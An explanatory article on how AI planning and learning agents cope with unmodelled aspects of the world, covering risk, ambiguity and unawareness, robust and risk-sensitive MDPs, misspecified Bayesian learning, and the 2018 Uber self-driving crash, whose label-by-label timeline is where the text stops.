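# AI agents in open worlds: planning and learning when much of the environment is not modelled

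## What are unknown unknowns, and what makes a world open?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot or a trading program. It plans with a model, which is a description of the world. An unknown unknown is an aspect of the world that the model does not represent at all, while a known unknown is something the model represents but whose value or probability is uncertain. A world is open if states, objects, actions or effects outside the model can occur, and closed if the model covers everything that can occur. Much of the theory of planning and machine learning assumes a closed world, but hospitals, roads and markets are open.

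Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. Its designers have given it a failure rate for the lift, say one call in fifty, from the maintenance records. The robot cannot tell whether the lift will come this time, but it can use the failure rate to choose between the lift and the long ramp. This is called risk, because the robot's model includes the possible outcomes and a probability for each.

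A fire door on the third floor is sometimes locked at night. The robot's model has a variable for whether the door is open or locked, but nobody has recorded how often it is locked. This is ambiguity, where the model includes the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

Then a cleaner mops the corridor. The model has variables for positions, doors, the lift and the battery, but none for a wet floor, so it cannot assign a wet floor any probability, not even zero. This is unawareness, which means that an agent's own description of the problem lacks a possibility, action or variable. The wet floor is an unknown unknown, while the lift and the door are known unknowns because the model includes them.

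### The model a planning agent works with

The standard way to write down the robot's problem is as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the pharmacy with the lift working and its battery at 80 per cent. An action is something the robot can do, such as calling the lift. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward R(s, a) scores each step, with points for a delivery and a small penalty for each minute. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

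A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, writes the usual goal as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over T steps from a starting state s₀:

E[ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + … + R(s_T, π(s_T)) | s₀ ]

The transition probabilities for any one action have to add up to one. If the robot calls the lift, the lift comes with probability 0.98 and fails with probability 0.02, so no probability is left for a state that nobody listed.

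An agent seldom starts with all the right numbers, so it has to learn them by choosing from a set of candidate descriptions of the world, called its model class (or often "hypothesis class" in machine learning). For the hospital robot, the class might contain one MDP for every possible rate at which the fire door is locked, with everything else the same. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the class. If the robot were unsure only about that rate, and the rate were steady, the assumption would hold, and the robot could estimate the rate accurately by trying the handle on enough nights.

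The wet floor violates the assumption because the robot's wheels grip in every candidate, so every candidate is false. This is called misspecification. Treating slips as noise, by learning that "move forward" sometimes fails, would be enough if they came at a steady rate, each independent of the last. But a mopped floor stays wet for a while, gets wet again the next evening, and may leave the robot on its side among broken vials, a state that is not on the list. A Bayesian learner, which shifts its belief among the candidates as data arrive, may then become confident in a false one.

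In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward, makes closed-world assumptions throughout. Researchers typically assume that they will deploy an agent in the same environment they trained it in, and that this environment will not change. A Markov decision process (MDP) can include a state for a wet floor, but only if a person or a learning process adds it.

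Whether a world is open depends on the model as well as on the world. Chess is closed for a program whose model contains the rules, since the rules fix every legal position and move. A robot arm using the same model on a real board faces an open world, because the model does not cover events such as a sleeve knocking over a bishop. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, the summary of a grant to Dietterich, describes open worlds as ones in which the agent leaves most aspects of the environment unmodelled. That is probably true of any real building, though even one missing variable can cause trouble if the agent's task depends on it.

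### Where the terms come from

The distinction is older than the field. The American economist Frank Knight wanted to know why businesses make profits, given that perfect competition should push prices down to costs. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he argued that measurable hazards do not explain those profits. He borrowed the example of a champagne producer whose bottles sometimes burst. Because a nearly constant share of them burst, the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost, like wages, and passes it on to the customer. Insurance turns fire losses into a similar fixed cost by pooling many buildings. Knight called such measurable hazards "risk", held that they are in effect not uncertainty at all, and reserved "uncertainty" for what nobody can measure.

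Knight sorted probability judgements by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chances for a perfect die in advance, but for fires they have to tabulate past cases. When a manufacturer is deciding whether to enlarge a factory, Knight saw no valid basis for grouping the case with others, because the situation is too close to unique. The manufacturer still estimates the outcome, and even how good that estimate is, but neither estimate is a measured frequency.

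Knight's text does not settle whether his "uncertainty" means ambiguity or unawareness. For a hazard to count as harmless, Knight requires that the business know all the alternative possibilities and the probability of each, and either condition can fail. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, point out that Knight never states whether the set of possible events is known under uncertainty, though they think the text implies that it is. One of Knight's illustrations fits their reading. In it, a man knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. He faces ambiguity about the proportions, whereas a blue ball would be a possibility he was unaware of.

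The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous on 12 February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, took questions about Iraq. According to the transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. Rumsfeld answered that besides known knowns and known unknowns there are unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", which tend to be the difficult ones. When asked whether this was an unknown unknown, he declined to say. A reporter objected that the question had been about what evidence Rumsfeld knew of. People in American defence procurement were already using the phrase by the late 1960s for technical problems that nobody had foreseen.

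Rumsfeld was talking about what people know. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied the phrase to machines in a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2017. For Dietterich, known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns are the aspects that its models do not capture. An engineer can often check whether a robot's model leaves something out by reading its list of variables. This is much harder with a large neural network, because nobody wrote down its internal variables. Dietterich also distinguishes what a model leaves out from what it gets wrong. If the lift fails one time in ten and the model says one in fifty, the model contains an error that better data will correct. But if the model has no variable for a wet floor, more data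 about the lift will not add one.

Dietterich divides the history of AI along the same lines. From 1958 to 1984 researchers worked on known knowns: theorem proving, checkers, chess and planning in toy worlds of blocks, where the only uncertainty came from unfinished computation. Around 1980 they turned to known unknowns, using probability theory to handle uncertain quantities in problems such as medical diagnosis. Dietterich believed that by the time of the address a third period had begun, in which AI systems would have to act robustly amid things they do not model.

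The vocabulary is still unsettled, and "Knightian uncertainty" is the term used least consistently. Lehman and colleagues use it for unknown unknowns, and count anything with known or estimable parameters as risk. Barth and Schreft use it for both ambiguity and unawareness. They also class measurable risk as "known knowns", a category most AI researchers would reserve for certainties.

| Hospital case | Term used from here on | Barth and Schreft | Lehman and colleagues |
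|---|---|---|---|
| The lift fails at a known rate | Risk (a known unknown) | Known known | Risk (a known unknown) |
| The door is locked at an unknown rate | Ambiguity (a known unknown) | Known unknown, "Knightian" | Risk, if the rate can be estimated |
| The floor is wet and the model has no variable for it | Unawareness (of an unknown unknown) | Unknown unknown, "Knightian" | Unknown unknown, "Knightian" |

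From here on, "ambiguity" and "unawareness" do the work, and "Knightian" appears only where a source uses it.

Some economists have rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as a representative sceptic, argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. This argument has some force against ambiguity, since the hospital night porter's choices among a series of bets on the fire door would reveal a probability of sorts. It is much weaker against unawareness, because nobody can offer a bet on an event without identifying it. Lehman and colleagues cite a remark by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King that before the wheel was invented, nobody could talk about the probability of its invention, because identifying that event would have meant inventing the wheel. Friedman largely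 concedes this point by limiting his claim to "conceivable" events. Decision theorists have since built formal theories of unawareness to work out what rational choice could mean for someone who cannot conceive of some of the possible events.

### Why not build a complete model?

AI researchers found decades ago how hard it is to add every missing variable to a model, when they tried to write down in logic what a simple action requires. The difficulty, known as the qualification problem, is that the success of an action depends on many more conditions than anyone is usually aware of. Starting a car, for example, requires fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but also that there is no potato in the tail pipe. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) traces the problem to a 1977 paper by John McCarthy, one of the field's founders.

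Adding "no potato" to the list of strict preconditions does not help much. The agent would then have to inspect the tail pipe before every trip, and as Thielscher notes, the pipe could still become clogged while the driver walked round to the front door. The usual approach is to assume by default that unlikely obstacles are absent, and to withdraw that assumption when there is evidence of one. This handles obstacles that somebody has thought of, such as the potato. But an action can also fail after the agent has ruled out every cause it knows of. Thielscher calls such a failure "miraculous" and attributes it to our partial knowledge of the world. The hospital robot has this kind of failure when its wheels spin on a wet floor even though the battery is full and the path is clear.

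The ramification problem is the difficulty of specifying all the indirect effects of an action. In Thielscher's small formal version, putting a potato into a car's tail pipe has the single direct effect that the pipe contains a potato. If the pipe was clear beforehand, applying only this effect produces a description in which the pipe contains a potato but is not clogged. That violates a rule of the domain, so a separate causal rule has to add that the potato clogs the pipe. Every indirect effect needs some rule of this kind. Dietterich concludes more generally that nobody can enumerate all the preconditions or all the consequences of an action. For example, a robot that waits beside a door may be blocking the way for a bed.

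Suppose, though, that one could list everything. Dietterich argues that it would still be a mistake, and sums up the theory of machine learning in a rough proportion:

error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data

On this formula, a model twice as complex needs twice the data to reach the same error rate. Complexity can also grow much faster than the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give the robot 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Adding twenty more, such as wet floors, parked beds and fire drills, gives 2³⁰, a little over a billion, most of which the robot will never visit. Some variables have little to do with each other, such as the wetness of a corridor and the state of the lift, and a model that uses this structure needs much less data than one that learns a separate number for every state. Even so, a model of everything would be far too large to learn from any hospital's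 records.

Designers leave things out of an agent's model, often on purpose, so a thing can be unknown to the agent but known to its designer. The people who built the robot knew that floors get wet. Nassim Taleb makes a similar point about "black swans", which are extreme, unexpected events. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for many people, but not for those who planned them. Barth and Schreft, who report this example, dislike the dependence on the observer and define a black swan by what was commonly thought possible. The dependence is not a problem for an AI agent, because the agent's own model is a natural reference point.

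What people can do about something a robot does not know about depends on who else knows about it. If the designers know about wet floors, they can fit a moisture sensor or keep the robot out of the corridors during cleaning hours. Lehman and colleagues criticize most research on robust machine learning for addressing only limited classes of risk that the experimenter anticipated. If no one has thought of a hazard, the only precautions available are those that do not depend on identifying it. Experiments are limited in a similar way, because experimenters can test the robot only on surprises they have thought of themselves, such as a wet floor they hide from it.

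## How do planning and learning work when the uncertainty has been modelled?

Researchers have good methods for handling known unknowns, such as the hospital robot's lift and fire door, and have proved that several of these methods work. Every method starts from a list of what can happen.

### Maximising expected return

Suppose a trip by lift takes the robot 2 minutes and the ramp takes 6. If the lift doesn't come, the robot gives up waiting and uses the ramp, for a total of 11 minutes. If the lift fails once in fifty calls, calling it takes 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 11 = 2.18 minutes on average, so the robot should call it. The ramp would be better only if the lift failed more than 44 per cent of the time.

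A whole delivery round is a long chain of such choices, and the usual way to plan one is to work backwards from the end. Let V_k(s) be the highest expected total reward the agent can get from state s with k steps left, so that V₀(s) = 0. Then

V_k(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′) ], with the sum over all states s′

This is a Bellman equation. The planner computes V₁ for every state, uses V₁ to compute V₂, and continues up to T steps. The best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum. For tasks with no fixed end, planners usually multiply the sum by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

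The planner needs every part of the MDP in advance, and a state missing from the MDP has no effect on the expected values the planner calculates, however bad reaching that state would be.

### Learning the missing numbers

The robot does not know how often the fire door is locked. Suppose its designers allow two possible rates, 10 per cent of nights and 50 per cent of nights, and give each a probability of one half. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each rate's probability by the chance of its observation under that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If it finds the door locked on the first night, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that the 50 per cent rate is correct rises to 0.25 / 0.30, or 83 per cent, and the robot's forecast of a locked door the next night rises from 30 to 43 per cent.

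Dietterich describes a general version of this as the dominant approach to known unknowns in AI. Researchers identify the variables whose values are uncertain, define a joint probability distribution over them, and condition it on what the agent observes. They can also treat the distribution's parameters as uncertain variables. But they have to list the variables and the candidates, and a candidate that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because each update multiplies its current probability. An ordinary Bayesian agent chooses actions by averaging over the candidates, while a pessimistic one plans for the worst candidate it still considers plausible.

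### Exploring by optimism

The robot gets evidence about the door only by going there, which costs time if the door turns out to be locked. It therefore has to decide when exploring is worth the cost. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a simple answer, which is to assume the best about anything the agent has not tried often enough. Their algorithm, R-MAX, takes as inputs the number of states N, the number of actions, an upper bound Rmax on the reward per step, a tolerance ε, an acceptable probability of failure, and the mixing time T. The mixing time is roughly how many steps a good policy needs before its average reward comes within ε of its long-run value. The agent then proceeds as follows:

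1. It builds a fictitious model in which every action in every state earns Rmax and leads to an imaginary extra state, where every action earns Rmax for ever.
2. It computes the best T-step policy for this model and follows it.
3. It records where each action leads. Once it has tried an action in a state K₁ times, it marks that pair as known and replaces the fictitious entries with the observed reward and frequencies.
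4. It computes a new policy and repeats.

The fictitious rewards are never lower than the real ones, so the agent's plan is worth at least as much in the fictitious model as the best T-step plan is in the real world. Apart from small errors in the estimates for known pairs, the two models differ only along paths that reach an unknown pair. So if the agent's real average reward falls short of the best by more than some margin m, the agent has at least an m/Rmax chance of trying an unknown pair within T steps, and so learning something. There are only finitely many pairs to learn about, so the learning eventually ends.

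From this, Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-MAX comes within 2ε of the best expected return of any policy with mixing time T, except with the allowed probability of failure. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and the inverse of the allowed failure probability, but it can still be very large. The agent has to try each action in each state K₁ times before marking it as known, and K₁ is at least (4·N·T·Rmax/ε)³. With ten states, a mixing time of ten steps, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is at least 64 billion tries.

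The proof also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent always recognises the state it is in, and they consider their result interesting mainly where the agent can get from any state to any other. Such reachability matters near a staircase, because R-MAX assigns the highest possible value to rolling off the top step until the robot has tried it K₁ times. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, add that the agent may discover new states but must know all the available actions. Their own variant, URMAX, removes this requirement. An "unknown" pair in R-MAX is thus a known unknown, since the agent has an entry for it and counts how often it has tried it.

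### Planning against an adversary

R-MAX makes the agent assume the best about what it has yet to learn. If a mistake would be serious, designers may prefer a more cautious method, such as robust optimisation. The agent then picks the plan with the best worst case, as if an adversary will set the uncertain numbers after the plan is chosen.

An unrestricted adversary tends to make the agent far too cautious, so Dietterich recommends giving the adversary a budget. Suppose a delivery round has five legs of 2 minutes each, and any leg might take up to 2 minutes longer. The round takes 20 minutes if the adversary can delay every leg, but 13 if the delays can total no more than 3 minutes. A robot carrying medicine that spoils after 15 minutes would reject the round in the first case and accept it in the second. A designer can solve the problem for a series of budgets to see how much performance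 the agent loses with each increase in robustness. If the objective, the constraints and the limits on the adversary are all linear, the problem remains a linear program, which computers solve easily.

Many people who train classifiers use robust optimisation without calling it that. A linear support vector machine separates two classes of example with a flat boundary. To stop it from fitting accidents of the training data, practitioners regularise it, which means minimising its errors plus a penalty of λ times the size of its coefficients. They usually set λ by trial and error. Dietterich reports a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that this regularisation is equivalent to minimising the errors while an adversary shifts the training points by a total distance of up to λ. The adversary can change the value of any measured feature, but it cannot add a feature or a third class.

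Robust MDPs apply the same idea to planning. For each state and action, the designer gives a set of transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return when the adversary picks the worst member of each set. If the estimate of 0.98 for the lift might be off by 0.05, the adversary sets it to 0.93. The average trip then takes 0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 11 = 2.63 minutes, and the robot should still call the lift. When there are many possible next states, the adversary ranks them by value and moves probability from the best to the worst until it reaches the limits of the set.

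Most work on robust MDPs assumes that the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, a condition called rectangularity. The planner can then still work backwards one step at a time, choosing the action with the highest worst-case value in each state.

Several results from 2026 concern how quickly a computer can solve robust MDPs exactly. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers the case in the lift example, where each probability may be off by up to a fixed amount. It proves that policy iteration, a standard algorithm, is strongly polynomial if the discount factor is fixed, which means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms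 for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends such guarantees to several other kinds of uncertainty set. It also shows how to write any robust MDP with linear limits on the adversary as a single linear program that gives the exact optimal value and policies.

At the time, nobody knew whether linear programming had a strongly polynomial algorithm. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has since found one. Combined with Zhong and Ye's construction, the new algorithm should make their whole class of robust MDPs solvable in strongly polynomial time when the discount is fixed. The designer still has to supply the same information. In Asadi and colleagues' definition, for example, every state and action comes with a list of possible next states, and the adversary has to spread its probability over that list.

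### Guarding against the worst outcomes

Even with exact probabilities, a good average return can include some very bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible return.

Take two policies for the robot. Policy A has ten equally likely returns: 1, 2 and eight 8s. Policy B always gives 5.

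| | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 |

The worst fifth of A's returns are 1 and 2, which average 1.5. An agent that maximises the mean chooses A, and one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 chooses B. The preference switches at an α of about 0.43, so the designer's choice of α affects which option the agent chooses.

Dietterich illustrates the trade-off with a policy whose returns are mostly high but have a long tail of low ones. The worst tenth of its returns average 3.06, a measure called CVaR at 0.1. The policy that maximises this measure raises it to 3.94, but gives up significant reward at the top end. Dietterich thinks this may be a good trade-off when managing an endangered species, because a plan can have a high expected reward even if the species dies out a quarter of the time.

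CVaR looks like a way of coping with bad luck under a correct model, whereas robust MDPs are for models with wrong numbers. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the two kinds of caution are closely related. In their version of the adversary's game, the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step t by factors δ_t. The new probabilities must still add up to one, and along any path the agent might take, the product of the factors must not exceed a budget η:

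δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ η

For any policy, the expected return under the worst changes an adversary with budget η can make equals the policy's CVaR at α = 1/η. Maximising CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore the same as maximising expected return against an adversary with a budget of 10.

The proof starts from the fact that the probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary's factors combine into one multiplier for the whole path. This multiplier lies between 0 and η, and it averages 1 across all paths. The adversary does the most harm by giving the full multiplier η to the worst paths until they account for all the probability, and those paths make up the worst 1/η of the original distribution. For policy A with α = 0.2, the budget is 5, so the adversary can raise the probabilities of the returns 1 and 2 from 0.1 to 0.5 each. The 8s then have probability 0, and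 the mean is 1.5.

The budget covers the whole path. If the total is a factor of 10 and the adversary uses a factor of 5 on the first step, it has only a factor of 2 left for the rest of the path. In a rectangular robust MDP, the worst can happen at every step, so Chow and colleagues regard their version as much less conservative.

They tested it on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. They computed each policy on one map, then ran it on altered maps in which each obstacle had a 50 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. In 400 runs, the policy that minimised expected cost failed more than 120 times, while a more cautious policy, with α = 0.11, failed 5 times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's average cost was only about 4 per cent higher, at 18.878 against 18.137.

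This result is better than the theorem guarantees. Moving an obstacle into a cell that the vehicle's map shows as free makes a previously harmless path end in a crash, rather than just changing the probabilities of outcomes already in the model. The cautious policy presumably succeeded because a route that stays well clear of an obstacle usually still avoids it when it moves by one cell. Caution about a modelled hazard can therefore also protect against similar hazards outside the model, but the test provides little evidence about hazards of a different kind.

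The theorem still holds, but the planning algorithm in the same paper can compute the wrong value. The algorithm works backwards like the Bellman equation while keeping track of the current risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of the error. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it always gets 10. In the other it can take a safe 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. At α = 0.5 the best possible CVaR is 0, achieved by playing safe, but the algorithm computes 4. The calculation in effect lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary has divided the budget between the two states, while a real agent has to commit first. The crash counts from the grid still stand because they came from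 running the policies.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that improving this type of algorithm cannot fully solve the problem. Chow and colleagues had hoped to compute a single policy that is optimal for every starting α. In an example adapted from Hau and colleagues, such a policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same current risk level, depending on whether the starting α was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting α.

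### What the adversary cannot change

Godbout and Durand also observe that the adversary in the CVaR theorem multiplies probabilities, so it affects only events whose probability is above zero. With a budget of 5, for example, it can turn a probability of 0.1 into 0.5. The adversary in a robust MDP often has slightly more freedom. If the designer allows each probability to be off by 0.05, the adversary can raise a state's probability from zero to 0.05, as long as that state is on the list of possible next states. A designer could add a state called "something else" to the list, but would then have to decide how bad it is and which actions might lead there.

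Suppose policy A uses the lift and policy B uses a long corridor, and the designers calculated B's constant return of 5 using a model that omits wet floors. B's CVaR is 5 at every α because the adversary has only one outcome to reweight. A planner that maximises CVaR at 0.2 will therefore send the robot down the corridor every evening, even when the cleaner has just mopped it.

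## What breaks when the true world lies outside the agent's model?

Experience would correct a wrong failure rate for the lift, but it may not teach the robot to avoid the wet corridor. If the true environment is not in the model class, none of the agent's candidate models is correct, so the agent can become more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

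Suppose an agent has to estimate how often a fair coin lands heads. Its model class contains only two candidates, 30 per cent and 60 per cent, and it starts by treating them as equally likely. It flips the coin 100 times and gets 50 heads.

Each head is twice as likely under the 0.6 candidate as under the 0.3 candidate, so it doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. Each tail multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are

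(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1

The agent is now 99.9 per cent sure of a false candidate. It would pay almost 60 pence for a bet that returns £1 on heads, and would lose nearly 10 pence a flip on average. More data makes it surer, and after 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1 in favour of that candidate.

These odds don't show that anything is wrong, because the rescaling in Bayes' rule removes any sign that both candidates fit the data badly. A separate check of the fit would expose the error, because a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads should give about 600 heads in 1,000 flips, and 500 is more than six standard deviations below that.

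A larger class of models can fix this problem but still leave out the true world. An agent that considered every rate of heads from 0 to 1 would soon settle near 0.5. But suppose the coin is sticky, and repeats its last result nine times out of ten. The agent still settles near 0.5, which is the correct long-run rate, but it forecasts a 50 per cent chance of heads after a head, when the true chance is 90 per cent. A corridor that stays wet for a while after mopping causes the same kind of error.

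### Where belief settles

The 0.6 candidate wins because it is the less bad of the two. The usual measure of "bad" here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true distribution is p₀ and a candidate is p, then

K(p₀, p) = Σ p₀(x) · log( p₀(x) / p(x) ), with the sum over all outcomes x

With natural logarithms, the divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 for the 0.6 candidate and 0.087 for the 0.3 candidate. The difference, 0.067, is how much each flip adds on average to the logarithm of the odds. Over 100 flips it adds up to about 6.68, the logarithm of 794.

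Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version, in which belief concentrates around the candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their main conditions are:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The closest candidate is at a finite divergence from the truth.
- The agent's starting beliefs give enough probability to candidates near the closest one.
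- The model class is not too complex for the amount of data.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, trace the study of this problem to a 1966 paper by Berk. They assume a single closest candidate. If two are equally close, the agent may never settle on either. For example, if the candidates for the fair coin are 0.3 and 0.7, each head multiplies the odds for 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the logarithm of the odds is a random walk. After 100 flips, the agent favours 0.7 by nearly 4,800 to 1 if 55 were heads, and favours 0.3 just as strongly if 45 were. If the flips continue forever, it will switch between the two candidates infinitely often.

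The finite-divergence condition also rules out some of the worst surprises. If every candidate gives an event zero probability and the event happens anyway, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. Engineers often avoid this by adding noise to a model so that no observation has zero probability. The learner can then continue, but it attributes the surprise to noise.

Some guarantees survive misspecification. In *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare the candidates to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. The agent's total loss exceeds that of any expert by at most log(1/π), where π is its initial trust in that expert and loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The coin agent therefore predicts almost as well as the 0.6 candidate, however long it runs. They warn that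 an agent without a true candidate may still have badly calibrated probabilities, poor estimates of averages and hidden quantities, and a wrong picture of what causes what. The problem is hard to avoid, they explain, because an agent is part of its world, so an exact model of the world would have to contain the whole agent, including the model.

Predicting almost as well as the best candidate may not be enough for safety, because the divergence gives little weight to rare events. Suppose the robot crashes on one delivery in 10,000 and finds the fire door locked on half of them. Candidate A has the correct probability for the door but puts the crash rate at one in 10 million. Candidate B has the correct crash rate but puts the probability that the door is locked at 48 per cent. If the two events are independent, A's divergence is about 0.0006 and B's is about 0.0008. The agent's belief therefore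 settles on A, even though A understates the crash rate a thousandfold.

### When the agent's choices determine its data

The theorem also assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, but an agent that acts on its beliefs changes what it observes. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what can happen in the simplest case, with two actions and two wrong models. The agent uses Thompson sampling, a common method in which it picks a model at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and acts as if that model were true.

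Suppose the robot can use an east or a west corridor, and the points it earns vary randomly from trip to trip. The table shows the average points that two models predict and the true averages in two possible worlds.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's prediction | 5 | 3 |
| Model B's prediction | 2 | 4 |
| True average in world 1 | 4 | 6 |
| True average in world 2 | 3 | 2 |

Model A recommends east and model B recommends west. In world 1, trips east support A, since 4 is closer to A's prediction of 5 than to B's prediction of 2, and trips west support B. Following either model therefore produces data that favours it, so the robot's belief eventually settles on one of them, and which one depends partly on luck. If it settles on A, the robot goes east for ever and loses 2 points on every delivery. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming case.

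World 2 is the self-defeating case, in which each corridor turns out worse than predicted by the model that ranks it higher. Data from trips east fits model B better and data from trips west fits model A better, so the robot keeps switching, however much data it collects. With these numbers, the evidence for the two models balances when the robot uses each corridor half the time, and it loses half a point per delivery on average. In the remaining case, one model fits better whichever action the agent takes, and the agent's belief converges to that model.

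Regret here is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. It grows in proportion to the number of deliveries if the robot settles on the wrong corridor or never stops switching. It grows more slowly only if the robot's belief settles on a model that happens to lead it to the best action. Dai and colleagues describe a firm that tries out prices while learning demand. The firm may settle on the wrong price for good, or keep changing its prices even though demand is steady. Dai and colleagues expect endless switching among all the candidate models to become less common as the number of models grows.

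Economists call a resting point of this process a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept due to Esponda and Pouzo. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) states it for MDPs. In equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and its beliefs favour the candidate models closest to the truth. Closeness is weighted by how often the agent visits each state and action, so it depends on the agent's behaviour. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it must do so at such an equilibrium, though it may never settle.

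An agent can keep a wrong model even if it experiments. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) defines a stricter kind of equilibrium that survives experimentation, and the robot in world 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose it believes model A but goes west on one trip in ten to check. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 1, each trip east adds an average of 1.5 to the logarithm of the odds for A, and each trip west subtracts an average of 2.5. Ten trips therefore add an average of 11. The robot keeps predicting 3 points for the west corridor while regularly earning about 6 there, because its only other model makes worse predictions in the east.

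### Why optimisation makes it worse

An optimising agent tends to run into the errors in its model more often than an agent that picks plans at random. Dietterich observes that the best solution to an optimisation problem often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, as in linear programming, and that the model is most likely to be wrong there. If the robot's model predicts that faster is always better up to 1.5 metres per second, the planner will choose 1.5, even though the designers may have tested the brakes mostly at lower speeds.

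Errors also mislead an optimiser when no boundary is involved. If ten routes are all worth 5 points, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will average about 6.5. With a hundred routes, it will average about 7.5. The planner picks the route that the model overrates most, and the overrating tends to grow with the number of routes. Omitting a hazard from the model is an error of this kind, since it makes a dangerous route look better than it is.

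Lehman and colleagues argue that optimising only for listed conditions will remove safety margins that are useful in unlisted ones. For example, an aeroplane gains a little in normal conditions by carrying only enough fuel to reach its destination, but spare fuel is useful in many emergencies, including ones nobody has listed. They cite the mortgage crisis of 2007 as a real example, in which lenders assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated and optimised heavily on that basis.

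### A pedestrian outside the crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in unusual detail how the software interpreted the scene.

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along it. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured movement as long as the label stayed "pedestrian".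 Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
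| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

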